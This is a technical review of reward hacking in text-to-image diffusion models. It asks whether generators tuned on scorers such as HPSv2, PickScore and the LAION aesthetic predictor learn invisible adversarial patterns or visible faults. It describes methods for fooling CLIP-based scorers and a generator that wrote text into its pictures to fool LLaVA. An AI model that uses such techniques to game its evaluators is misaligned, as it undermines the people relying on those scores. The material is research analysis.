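No published work appears to have tested the LAION predictor, HPSv2, PickScore or ImageReward directly in this way. The evidence suggesting they can be fooled comes from CLIP and BLIP, the models they are built on.

CLIP is easy to mislead. Liu and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to a natural photograph and got a nearly identical picture with a much higher CLIP score for the chosen text. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) tried something harder. They wanted a single image that would match the titles of ten famous paintings better than the paintings themselves do. At each step they found the title with the lowest similarity to the image and changed the pixels to raise that similarity. The real paintings had similarities between 0.27 and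 0.33 with their own titles, while an unrecognisable image made from random pixels in this way reached about 0.54 with all ten.

The researchers attribute this to the *modality gap*. CLIP places pictures and texts in somewhat separate regions of its embedding space, so even a perfect match scores only about 0.3 out of a possible 1, which leaves room for arbitrary pixels to score higher than real pictures do. When the researchers moved the two regions closer together, the share of genuine pictures that the unrecognisable image outscored fell from 99.92% to 3.2% in a version of the test with 25 object categories. But a new image made for the shifted model still outscored 63%, so the gap is at most part of the explanation.

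Starting from an ordinary photograph and allowing changes of up to 15 levels, they reached similarities of 0.45 to 0.49, but with visible artifacts. Limits of 10 levels or less worked poorly. That doesn't conflict with Liu and colleagues' result, because raising one similarity is much easier than raising ten at once. Tuning a generator falls between these two tasks, because each picture has only one prompt but the same weights must work for all prompts.

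An attack on CLIP turns a picture's embedding towards the embedding of a text. The LAION predictor compares the picture's embedding with a fixed vector w instead, so the same attack works with w in place of the text embedding. HPSv2 and PickScore compare picture and prompt as CLIP does, but their weights are fine-tuned, which may make them more or less sensitive. Freiberger and colleagues also succeeded against BLIP, on which ImageReward builds. It would be surprising if any of these four scorers resisted such an attack, but nobody seems to have measured how many points an invisible change can add to an HPSv2 score. These results are much weaker evidence about HPSv3, which builds on neither CLIP nor BLIP.

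### When the search must stay among natural-looking images

A generator can't set pixels freely, which may make a scorer harder to fool. Freiberger and colleagues' third method searched for an image that Stable Diffusion's decoder could produce, using CLIP's scores but not its gradients. The resulting similarities were around 0.33, barely above those of the real paintings. The decoder takes 7,056 numbers for a picture with 338,688 pixel values, which reduces the linear argument's advantage over random changes from a factor of about 582 to 84. The lack of gradients may also have kept the similarities low, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

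Liu and colleagues used gradients to search only among pictures that a GAN could produce, but the search still raised the cat score of a picture that continued to show a dog. A generator's output can therefore look natural throughout and still have a falsely raised score. Averaging the score over altered copies of the picture made this harder, because a pattern then has to work on most of the copies at once.

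Another restriction applies to how the search moves through the space of images. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) starts from the fact that CLIP compresses 150,528 pixel values into 512 numbers. To a first approximation, the pixels of any picture can therefore change in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing the embedding. A good picture of a volcano shares its embedding with a vast number of images that look like noise, and plain gradient steps on the pixels lead to those noisy images.

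Their remedy is to write the picture as a sum of layers of different resolution, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, each stretched to full size:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

The search adjusts all the layers Pᵣ at once. The finest layer alone could produce almost any picture, but adjusting the coarser layers with it changes which pictures are easy to reach. The gradient for one cell of a coarse layer is roughly the sum of the gradients of all the pixels under it. Gradients that alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, as they do for fine noise, cancel in this sum, while gradients towards a darker sky or a brighter crater add up.

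Fort and Whitaker combined the layers with random shifts, added noise and three CLIP models. After 100 steps they had recognisable volcanoes and winter streets, though the models were not trained to generate pictures. Without the layers, the combination of shifts, noise and several models gave only hints of structure. The spectrum of the finished pictures fell off with frequency as it does in photographs. They had to penalise similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the search from writing out the prompt in letters. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) also uses the layered method, because unconstrained pixel optimisation tends to find quirks of one model that transfer poorly to others.

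So CLIP's gradient contains a signal about volcanoes as well as noise. Retraining the model that supplies the gradient can also change the balance between them. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, worked with a diffusion model that follows an image classifier's gradient at every denoising step to make the picture look more like, say, a hen. They cite an earlier proof that a classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its training loss or accuracy. The preference loss used for scorers has a related weakness, because it compares scores at the pictures in the dataset but doesn't constrain the gradient around them.

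Kawar and colleagues trained their classifier on pictures altered to fool it, so that small patterns would no longer change its output. Following an ordinary classifier's gradient had produced meaningless changes to a picture, whereas the robust classifier's gradient produced visible features of the class. In the diffusion model, FID fell from 5.91 without a classifier to 2.97 with the ordinary one and 2.85 with the robust one. The last improvement is small, presumably because the denoiser already removes much of the noise. Classifier gradients might also exploit the network behind FID, but human raters clearly preferred the robust version too. Recall, a measure of variety, fell from 0.65 without a classifier to 0.59 with the ordinary one and 0.56 with the robust one. Visible changes can thus still raise the score when a scorer is made less sensitive to hidden patterns, and the pictures may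 become more alike.

### Are the patterns meaningful?

It's natural to think of these patterns as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many are real regularities in the data that people can't see. Let y be a label, +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any number computed from a picture. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

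E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst small change δ to each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A *non-robust feature* helps predict an image's label, but small, deliberately chosen pixel changes can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a network will learn these features alongside visible ones such as ears and whiskers.

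In the main experiment, researchers slightly altered pictures of dogs until a network classified each one as a cat, then labelled them "cat". The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these pictures learned to recognise cats in unaltered pictures. The alterations must have contained something that real cat pictures also contain.

For a scorer, the label y would be which of two pictures people preferred. Suppose annotators mostly chose pictures from one good generator, and its decoder left a faint texture in everything it made. The texture would predict their choices, and the scorer could learn to reward it even though no annotator saw it. More ratings of the same kind would strengthen the association. Scorers trained on similar data could learn the same texture, so checking with a second scorer wouldn't reliably reveal that a gain came from fooling the first.

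Later work disputes how far this goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether networks can learn good representations from non-robust features alone, as they should if those features are as useful as natural ones, and concludes that they are not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use such features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. By contrast, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small patterns entangled with meaningful ones, and look senseless only in isolation. On that view, a pattern that raises a scorer's output might be a faint fragment of what sharp fur or woven cloth looks like.

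The attacks on quality models fit the blind-spot account better, at least for very small changes. Ran and colleagues' four models learned from the same collections of rated photographs, so all four could have learned the same hidden regularities. Yet pictures altered to mislead one model moved the others' ratings by only 2% to 11% of the possible maximum. But the four models differ in design, and different designs may pick up different regularities. A cleaner test would be to train the same scorer twice on the same ratings, from different random starting weights, and see whether a pattern made for one copy also raises the score given by the other.

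## What happens when the scorer's gradient trains the generator?

Gradient tuning starts from the same derivative that attackers use to raise a photograph's score, so it could plausibly fill a generator's pictures with invisible patterns. But an attacker changes the pixels of one picture, while gradient tuning changes the weights that produce every picture. In published runs, the pictures have mostly changed in visible ways. No published study seems to have measured whether they also contained invisible patterns.

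The chain rule gives the derivative of the score r with respect to the trained weights θ as a product:

∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂s · ∂s/∂x · ∂x/∂z₀ · ∂z₀/∂θ

Here s is the small copy of the picture that goes into the scorer, x is the full-size picture, and z₀ is the finished latent. Training computes the product from left to right, and most of the factors weaken some patterns more than others.

### From the score to the full-size picture

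The factor ∂r/∂s excludes nothing, so it contains the fine patterns that attacks use as well as a signal about colours and objects.

For the CLIP-based scorers, part of this signal is the same for every prompt. The LAION predictor's score is w·e + b, so its derivative with respect to the picture's embedding e is always w. The HPSv2 and PickScore scores are proportional to t·e, where t is the prompt's embedding, so the derivative is proportional to t. No gradient passes into the text encoder, as *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* points out, so training can raise the score only by changing the picture. CLIP places all texts in one region of its space, so the average of t over many prompts is far from zero. Moving e in the direction of that average tends to raise the score whatever the prompt, much as moving it along w does for the LAION predictor.

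The shrinking step then determines how the gradient spreads over the full-size picture. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes the finest frequencies, but a method that keeps only certain pixels would let a sparse grid through. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, shifted large pictures by a small random number of pixels before shrinking them, so that the small copy kept different pixels each time.

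### Through the decoder

Stable Diffusion's decoder outputs 48 pixel values for each latent number, so it cannot produce most possible pixel patterns. An arbitrary attack pattern therefore loses much of its strength when the decoder has to reproduce it.

The decoder can still produce fine texture. Clark and colleagues tuned a generator to make pictures that are hard to compress. They compressed and decompressed each picture with a differentiable version of JPEG and rewarded a large difference between the result and the original. The tuned generator filled both foreground and background with complex, high-frequency detail. When they trained too long, strong texture displaced the content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. So if a tuned generator's pictures have no visible grain, the decoder's limits probably don't fully explain it.

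### Through the denoising steps

At the last denoising step, the DDIM formula makes the gradient for the noise estimate ε equal to the latent's gradient times −σₜ/αₜ. This factor is a single number, so it filters nothing out. It is small because little noise remains by then, but that hardly reduces the changes to the generator's weights under AdamW, the optimiser Clark and colleagues used. AdamW divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a gradient that is always small changes the weights about as much as one that is always large. Clark and colleagues' one-step training went almost identically whether they capped the gradient's length at 0.001 or at 1,000.

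Further back, the gradient also has to pass through the denoiser itself. If ẑ₀ is an ideal denoiser's guess at the finished latent,

∂ẑ₀/∂zₜ = (αₜ/σₜ²) · Cov(z₀ | zₜ)

The covariance describes how the finished latents that could still come from zₜ vary. Suppose some of the possible pictures have a darker sky, but none has a faint grid. The gradient towards a darker sky then passes through, while the gradient towards the grid nearly vanishes. In principle, carrying the gradient through more steps should therefore favour changes that are found in ordinary pictures.

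Real denoisers only approximate this ideal, and long chains create additional problems. Wu and colleagues found that the gradient grows rapidly once it passes through 15 or more steps. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient through more than 30 steps was nearly perpendicular to the one-step gradient. Two runs that differ only in how many steps the gradient passes through can therefore change the weights in almost unrelated directions.

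Wu and colleagues' own method, DRTune, avoids this growth by stopping the gradient from flowing through the denoiser's input. Each step then only multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, so even the earliest trained step gets a scaled copy of the gradient at the finished latent, including any fine pattern in it. This lets DRTune train early steps with little computation, but it also skips the filtering that an ideal denoiser would provide. Most of their experiments train five steps spread evenly across fifty.

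### Into the shared weights

Gradient tuning usually trains a LoRA correction to the denoiser. Clark and colleagues also tried adding LoRA to the decoder and the text encoder, but this didn't improve their first results, so they left both frozen. In each LoRA layer, which adds BAx to the original output, the gradient for B is

Σ gᵢ (Axᵢ)ᵀ

where xᵢ is the layer's input at one position in one picture, and gᵢ is the gradient for its output there. The sum runs over every position and every picture in the batch. A change that raises the score everywhere adds up in this sum, whereas changes that suit only one picture mostly cancel.

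The parts of the gradient specific to single pictures mostly cancel over training, even when they are much larger than the part all pictures share. Suppose each picture's gradient has a shared part of size 1 and a picture-specific part of size 10 that points in a random direction. Clark and colleagues' smaller runs used 8,000 pictures (2,000 training steps with four pictures each). Over that many pictures, the shared parts add up to 8,000, but the picture-specific parts add up to only about 10 × √8,000, or 894. The generator can therefore learn a warmer palette or a recurring texture more easily than a pattern fitted to one picture.

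An experiment that Clark and colleagues abandoned suggests that much of the pixel gradient may be private in this sense. DRaFT-LV normally computes a new gradient each time it repeats the last step from a slightly noised latent. To save time, they tried computing the scorer's pixel gradient once and reusing it for these near-copies, but training became unstable and the generator didn't learn well. They suspect that the gradient at one copy poorly approximates the gradient at another. If so, part of the gradient changes even between pictures that look almost the same, and that part would add up to little over 8,000 different pictures.

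What the generator learns carries over well to new prompts. Clark and colleagues tuned one generator against HPSv2 with prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, and its average HPSv2 score rose from 27.0 to 34.7. Another, tuned with prompts from Pick-a-Pic, scored 33.3 on the same test, which is about 83% of the first generator's gain. They also found that a generator tuned on the names of 45 animals applied its learned style to quite different subjects.

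A universal pattern can be invisible, though. Research on watermarks, hidden messages that identify a picture's source, shows that shared weights can store a faint pattern. *AquaLoRA* (2024) first trains two small networks together, one that writes a secret message into the latent as a pattern and one that reads it back. It then fine-tunes a LoRA on the denoiser until the generator adds that pattern itself. *LoRA-Key* (2026) does something similar with a 48-bit message, using 3,000 prompts and 15,000 training steps, somewhat more than the 10,000 steps in Clark and colleagues' larger runs.

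But hiding such a pattern takes effort. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) reports visible artifacts in AquaLoRA's pictures and adds a training term to make the watermark fainter. *An Efficient Watermarking Method for Latent Diffusion Models via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) puts its LoRA in the decoder instead of the denoiser, and a much smaller one is enough there. The denoiser, which gradient tuning usually changes, may therefore be poorly suited to storing a faint pattern. Watermarking also trains directly for a chosen pattern, whereas a scorer's gradient would have to find a useful one without that target, and nothing in the usual objective favours keeping it faint.

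### The collapse on 45 animal prompts

Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first, but with more training the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring picture again and again.

This can happen because the LAION predictor ignores the prompt. The picture that scores highest for "cat" also scores highest for "horse", and nothing in the objective rewards making the two different. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw an even faster collapse when they carried the gradient through all fifty steps. Within two training epochs (passes through the training prompts), their generator made the same image regardless of the prompt.

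Scores can be high enough to show that tuning has gone too far. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, DRTune reached an average aesthetic score of 10.36. The ratings in the predictor's training data stopped at 10, so the predictor was extrapolating beyond its data. Wu and colleagues observe that an over-optimised generator's pictures can look worse despite having a very high aesthetic score.

To restore variety, Clark and colleagues added *dropout* to the aesthetic predictor, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero on each use. The generator still collapsed when they dropped 95% of the values. This may seem to show that the predictor's preference is very robust, because a fragile trick should fail when so little of the predictor remains.

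But the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Dropout normally scales up the values it keeps, by a factor of 20 in this case, so that the average stays the same. If it acts only on the linear layers that turn the embedding into a score, the average over many random draws is still

E[ r ] = w·e + b

and the average derivative is still w. Dropout then adds randomness to each training step without changing the average direction of training. It also leaves CLIP's image encoder untouched, and any hidden pattern would have to act through that encoder. So the persistence of the collapse doesn't rule out invisible patterns. It mainly shows that noise in the final layers can't supply the missing reward for variety.

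Clark and colleagues also tried rewarding variety directly. They paired up the pictures in each batch and added a term for how different the two in each pair were, measured either in pixels or with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Neither measure worked well. A large weight on LPIPS made the pictures more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and led to overly stylised pictures.

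Collapse can also produce visible noise. In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tuned all of the denoiser's weights instead of a LoRA and compared several gradient methods. Without a KL penalty, the model tuned by direct backpropagation could no longer follow prompts such as "a painting of a pig" after 500 training steps and produced "texture-like noise patterns". *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) also reports over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise after tuning on ImageReward. Clark and colleagues' LoRA runs collapsed to a recognisable picture instead. LoRA limits the correction to small matrices, which may keep the output more natural, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

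### Tuning a generator until a classifier labels its animals "cat"

The experiment by Clark and colleagues that is most informative about invisible patterns used ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, instead of an image scorer. They tuned a generator so that ResNet-50 would label its pictures as cats even though the prompt was "bear", "dog" or "mouse". The reward was the log probability that ResNet-50 gave to "cat", and the gradient passed from the classifier into the generator's LoRA weights.

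Classifiers of this kind are the standard example of networks that invisible changes can fool. An attacker with the same gradient could have obtained the label "cat" without visibly changing the dog. The tuned generator instead changed the pictures visibly, giving the animals cat-like texture while mostly keeping their shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's known tendency to rely on texture more than shape.

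This result shows that a generator trained with a scorer's gradient won't necessarily learn an invisible pattern, even when such a pattern can fool the scorer. In this experiment the scorer was easy to fool and its full gradient was available, yet tuning produced a visible change that people could also recognise as cat-like. That is consistent with the generator using the same weights for every image, because cat-like texture works on every animal and the denoiser can already draw it. Kawar and colleagues had to retrain a classifier to get such visible features from its gradient, but Clark and colleagues got them from an ordinary classifier by passing its gradient through a generator.

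Tuning against OWL-ViT, an object detector that looks for whatever objects a text query names, gave similar results. Before tuning, most pictures for the prompt "a farmer market" had people in the background. After the generator was tuned to lower the detector's scores for people, all the pictures contained only vegetables. The generator had stopped drawing people, rather than adding a hidden pattern that kept the detector from finding them. When detections of strawberries were rewarded instead, pictures of fruit bowls gradually filled with strawberries.

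The published cat examples cover only three kinds of animal, and Clark and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, so they could have missed a faint pattern that raised the probability of "cat" alongside the texture. The reward also keeps rising after the label has flipped, until the probability reaches 1, so a hidden pattern might even have come first and the texture later. Checking whether the label survives JPEG compression, and testing pictures from early in the run, would help settle this. Still, anyone who argues that gradient tuning is simply an adversarial attack has to explain why a generator trained to fool a classifier learned to draw fur.

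### Does training on the last step change only fine detail?

Late denoising steps control fine detail, so one might predict that a generator trained only through its last step will learn fine noise, and perhaps an invisible pattern, while the content and overall look of its pictures stay the same.

Clark and colleagues ran experiments that don't support this prediction. They varied K, the number of final steps that carry the gradient, and measured the average HPSv2 score after 10,000 training steps.

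| Final steps that carry the gradient | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 27.0 |
| 50 | 30.3 |
| 30 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 34.3 |
| 5 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 34.7 |
| 1, with extra noisy copies (DRaFT-LV) | 35.4 |

Training through one step worked about as well as training through five and much better than training through all fifty. Training through many steps probably works poorly because the gradient explodes. Capping the gradient's length at 0.001 helped the fifty-step version substantially, but it still did worse than the one-step and five-step versions.

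They then tested which steps the new weights affect. They generated pictures with the original weights for most of the fifty steps and switched to the tuned weights near the end. The pictures changed substantially only when the tuned weights were used for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, so using them for just the last two was not enough to reproduce the tuned generator's new look. In the reverse test, with the tuned weights first and the original ones afterwards, using the tuned weights early also mattered. Training on only the last step had therefore affected the whole process.

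Wu and colleagues' comparison shows where this spread stops. They gave six gradient methods two hours each on the same four processors. One reward measured mirror symmetry:

‖I − flip(I)‖₁ / std(I)

This measure compares the picture I with its mirror image, and dividing by the spread of pixel values keeps a plain grey picture from scoring well. Perfect symmetry gives 0. DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, ended at 0.76 and DRaFT with ten steps at 0.73, while DRTune reached 0.055. A last-step gradient can evidently change style throughout a picture but can't train the generator to arrange a scene in two matching halves.

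It can affect which objects appear, however. Another reward penalised detectable books in pictures whose prompts asked for books. After tuning, the average detection score was 0.10 for DRaFT-LV and 0.0001 for DRTune. AlignProp, which varies the number of steps at random, averaged 0.93. It also did badly on symmetry, at 0.78, even though it trains early steps. Each of its updates takes much longer, so two hours may have been too short. The low detection scores could come from a pattern that hides the books, but the farmers' market pictures make that less likely.

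Researchers disagree about how many steps to train. Prabhudesai and colleagues tuned on HPSv2 and got the opposite order from Clark and colleagues. On their scale, training one step scored 2.91, ten steps scored 3.14 and a random number of steps scored 3.30. In 71% of answers, people comparing pairs of pictures favoured AlignProp's image quality over that of ReFL, which trains a single step. AlignProp also reached higher scores, so the preference may reflect more effective training as much as the number of steps trained. The two groups' studies differ in learning rate, sampler and LoRA size, and any of these could reverse the order when gradients are prone to explode.

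Sending gradients through more steps doesn't prevent reward hacking either. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes tuning all of a model's weights on HPSv2 with gradients through half of its fifty steps. HPSv2 still occasionally gave very high scores to poor pictures, and the researchers stopped training early to limit this.

### Training at early or late noise levels

The researchers behind *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory* tested timing more directly. To train at an early, very noisy stage, ReFL has to guess the finished picture in one step, and the guess is poor. Their method, Direct-Align, starts from a finished latent z₀ and adds noise n that they know exactly:

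zₜ = αₜ z₀ + σₜ n

It then removes most of that noise using the known values and leaves only a small share δ for the denoiser to estimate:

ẑ₀ = ( zₜ − δ ε − (σₜ − δ) n ) / αₜ

If δ is small, the recovered picture is good enough to score even when zₜ is mostly noise. The gradient passes through only one denoiser call at any noise level, so the method can vary the noise level without changing the number of steps that carry the gradient, which was not possible in the DRaFT experiments.

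Researchers tuned three versions of the generator FLUX.1-dev on PickScore. The first was trained only at the earliest 25% of noise levels, the second only at the latest 25%, and the third at all levels. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three versions' images, looking for ones that were too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail, and marked the worst as hacked.

Annotators flagged hacking much more often in the generator trained only at late levels. Training at all levels also led to a considerable rate of hacking, which the researchers attribute to the late levels. They think the late-only generator overfitted to PickScore's bias toward smooth pictures.

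This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late training yields only fine noise. Late steps control fine detail, so they can also remove it, and a scorer that favours smooth skin can train the generator to do that. Oversaturation is a broader effect, since it changes colour across the whole picture.

The experiment has its own limits. Annotators chose the worst of three pictures, which gives only a relative rate, so a version could look good just because another looked worse. The question also named the faults the researchers expected. Annotators looked only for visible faults, so their answers can't show whether the pictures had hidden patterns.

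Another comparison in the same work complicates the advice to train early. The researchers tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 and had annotators rate pictures for 500 prompts. The share of "excellent" ratings for realism was 8.2% for the original generator and 8.3% for DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step. It was 5.5% for ReFL and 5.9% for Direct-Align, which trains early levels and gives late ones less weight. If late training were always the main cause of unrealistic pictures, DRaFT-LV should have done worst. Its HPSv2.1 score rose slightly more than Direct-Align's, so a smaller gain doesn't explain its better realism rating. The effect of timing seems to depend on the scorer and the tuning method.

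*Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes reward hacking to applying one unchanging reward across the denoising steps, which it argues encourages shortcuts such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. But Direct-Align's early-only version also used a single reward, and annotators marked it as hacked less often than the late-only version. A constant reward therefore can't fully explain the smooth, oversaturated pictures in that test.

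### Has anyone measured invisible patterns in a tuned generator's pictures?

A study of whether gradient-tuned generators add invisible pixel patterns would need pictures from such a generator, evidence that part of their score depends on a pixel pattern, and a test showing that people can't see the pattern. No published study seems to have all three. Kim and Sim come closest. They measure how far a small pixel change could lower the scores of a DRaFT-tuned generator's pictures, but they don't test whether the generator had added anything that people couldn't see.

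Invisible patterns may account for part of the score gains in Clark and colleagues' experiments. Their generator tuned on PickScore raised the average HPSv2 score from 27.0 to 28.8, only 23% of the gain from tuning on HPSv2 itself. Most of the gain from tuning on HPSv2 therefore seems specific to that scorer, even though both scorers start from the same CLIP model. The difference could come from an invisible pattern that exploits HPSv2's particular weights, or from a visible style that HPSv2 rewards more than PickScore does. The two generators' pictures did look quite different, which is consistent with the second explanation.

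The step-switching experiment could help separate these explanations. When the tuned weights are active for only the last two steps, the picture stays close to the original. Clark and colleagues judged those pictures by eye, but someone could also score them. If their scores were already several points higher than the originals' and viewers couldn't tell the two apart, a hidden pattern would be the likely cause. If the score rose only as the new colours and textures appeared, the gain would mostly come from the visible style. The test needs no further training, but it would miss a pattern that forms in earlier steps.

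## What happens when the generator learns from scores alone?

Score-only tuning never computes the scorer's gradient, which attackers use to find invisible patterns, so it should rarely find them. It can still push a generator towards visible faults. Published score-only runs have produced gloss, oversaturated colour, grain and near-identical pictures.

### Why sampling rarely finds a pixel pattern

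A GRPO update compares pictures made from the same prompt, so it can act only on differences among them. If the pictures with warmer light score higher, training favours warmer light. The scores carry no information about a faint grid that the scorer would reward if none of the pictures contains one.

Any group of pictures contains random fine variation, and by chance some of it will line up slightly with a pattern the scorer rewards, but the gain is tiny. For a simple linear scorer, a pattern chosen with the gradient raises the score about 388 times as much as a typical random change of the same strength. The best of 16 random changes raises it only about 1.8 times as much as a typical one, which is less than half a percent of the gain from the gradient, and the best of 256 only about 2.8 times as much. Differences in pose, lighting and colour usually change the score far more than this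 fine variation does, so they largely determine which pictures training reinforces.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested which denoising steps matter by training an image version of the HunyuanVideo generator on only some of them. The first 30% of steps, which set the layout, contributed far more than their share, although training on them alone worked less well than training on all steps. So this generator seems to have learned mostly from large-scale differences.

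Learning also slows when the samples hardly differ. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the noise added at each sampling step while training a generator to write legible text. Progress was slow at a noise setting of 0.1 and much faster at 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Still more noise spoiled the pictures, the reward fell to zero and training failed. Gradient tuning doesn't need this variation, because the derivative gives the effect on the score of changes that no sample contains.

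### Where the argument weakens

Small chance gains can add up over many samples. Suppose the denoiser's output at one step is the mean of a Gaussian with spread σ, and the sampled move differs from that mean by σξ, where ξ is a random vector. The update multiplies the score by ξ/σ. If g is the gradient of the score at this point, and the score is roughly linear nearby, the average update is

E[ (g · σξ) ξ/σ ] = g

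On average, then, score-only tuning follows the same gradient, including the part that favours fine patterns. The obstacle is the randomness around the average. With N sampled pictures and d numbers in the latent, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is about

1 / √(1 + d/N)

The latent of a 512-by-512 picture in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 numbers. Black and colleagues collected 256 pictures per round of training, which gives a cosine of about 0.12 between the estimated and true gradients. After 50,000 pictures, which their runs reached in about four hours, the cosine would be about 0.87 if all the pictures shared one gradient and nothing else affected their scores. If the fine pattern accounted for only 1% of the variation in scores, the cosine would be about 0.17, so most of the estimated direction would still be random.

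Shared weights make some patterns easier to find. A pattern made of one tile (8 by 8 latent cells with four channels) repeated 64 times across the picture has only 256 free numbers, so an update restricted to such patterns would reach a cosine of about 0.71 with a single round of 256 pictures. The denoiser isn't restricted in exactly this way, but it applies many of the same weights at every position and for every prompt, which pools evidence across them.

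A generator can apply what it learns from some prompts to others, and can even learn to draw things it never produced before training. Black and colleagues trained on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator never managed to draw. Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, because there would have been no successful images to reinforce. The generator learned to draw it from prompts about other animals and activities.

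With enough samples, score-only tuning can match the scores that gradient tuning reaches. Xue and colleagues used it to raise Stable Diffusion 1.4's average score on HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2, from 0.239 to 0.365. ReFL, a gradient method, reached 0.357, and DDPO, another score-only method, reached 0.297. Score-only tuning is slower, however. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* reports that gradient methods visibly changed the images from the generator FLUX.1-dev within 30 training steps, while GRPO, which uses only scores, needed more than 100.

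Fine patterns might also arise from training the late denoising steps, where little besides fine detail can still change. *Explore or Converge?* proves that, for an ideal diffusion model, uncertainty about the finished picture shrinks as denoising goes on. It argues that further training on the last steps mainly amplifies local details to fit the reward. But DDPO and GRPO normally give every denoising step for a picture the same credit. A late step may therefore get credit for a high score that came from the layout, which makes it hard to learn which fine details helped.

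Score-only tuning most likely produces broad, visible changes first, and a faint universal pattern only after a very long run, if at all. No published study seems to have checked a score-only generator's pictures for such a pattern.

### What DDPO learned to exploit

Sometimes the reward directly favors noise. In one 2023 experiment with DDPO, Black and colleagues prompted a generator with 398 kinds of animal, saved each picture as a JPEG, and rewarded larger files. Fine grain and sharp edges are hard to compress, so the generator learned to add them, and with further training the animals turned into high-frequency noise. When the researchers rewarded smaller files instead, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left.

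This doesn't contradict the sampling argument. A pattern that fools a neural network has to match that network's weights, so finding it means searching through thousands of dimensions. But almost any grain makes a JPEG larger, and some sampled pictures are always grainier than others, so training only has to favour those. Clark and colleagues' gradient-tuned generator also filled its pictures with fine texture when they rewarded a similar quantity, so the reward explains the noise with either training method.

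In another well-known example, Black and colleagues asked the generator for a given number of animals and used LLaVA, a language model that also takes images, to judge whether the picture matched. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA accepted it. DDPO thus produced a typographic attack without access to LLaVA's gradient. The original generator occasionally produced bits of lettering, which training could then reinforce.

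Tuning against learned scorers changed the generator's style. With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the scorer, the generator went from making natural-looking photographs of animals to making drawings, probably because the highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork. In another experiment, the reward was the similarity between the prompt and LLaVA's description of the picture. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, although style was not an explicit part of the reward. The researchers suggest that the generator had seen animals doing human activities mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

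They also tuned a generator on ImageReward and used the aesthetic predictor as a held-out scorer. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures. For most of their examples, Black and colleagues chose by eye the last version of the generator before its pictures deteriorated, so the published samples understate how much the training can degrade pictures.

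### Does access to the gradient cause visible noise?

The main evidence that score-only tuning is safer comes from *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), a paper mostly by Pinterest researchers. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts and compared a score-only method derived from DDPO with four others. The two gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT, often produced over-detailed pictures with visible high-frequency noise. The researchers suggested that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they use the scorer's gradient directly.

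They then asked people to compare pictures for 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. People ranked the DDPO-style method first, reward-weighted training second, DRaFT third, ReFL fourth and RAFT last. Reward-weighted training trains on the original generator's pictures and gives more weight to those with higher scores. RAFT repeatedly trains a generator on its own highest-scoring pictures. The methods that came first, second and last don't use the scorer's gradient.

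The two methods also raised the score by different amounts. On one set of test prompts, ReFL raised the generator's average ImageReward score from 0.170 to 1.290, while the DDPO-style method raised it to 0.845. People may have disliked ReFL's pictures because its training raised the score more, and the DDPO-style method might have produced similar pictures if it had reached the same score.

DRaFT is a better comparison because it reached 0.818. Its average aesthetic score fell from 5.783 to 5.645, while the DDPO-style method's rose to 5.918. But DRaFT trained a LoRA with a much smaller batch and a learning rate 25 times higher, though LoRA often needs a higher rate. Most importantly, the DDPO-style method, unlike DRaFT, also included ordinary denoising training on real pictures, which the researchers had filtered for high aesthetic scores.

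When the researchers removed that extra training, their own score-only generator became prone to grain and its pictures looked less realistic. Score-only tuning can therefore produce visible grain too, and DRaFT might have produced less of it with the same extra training. ReFL did train on real pictures and still produced noise, which gives some support to the gradient explanation, but its score was much higher, so that comparison is also inconclusive. To isolate the cause, one would have to give both kinds of method the same extra training and compare their pictures at the same score.

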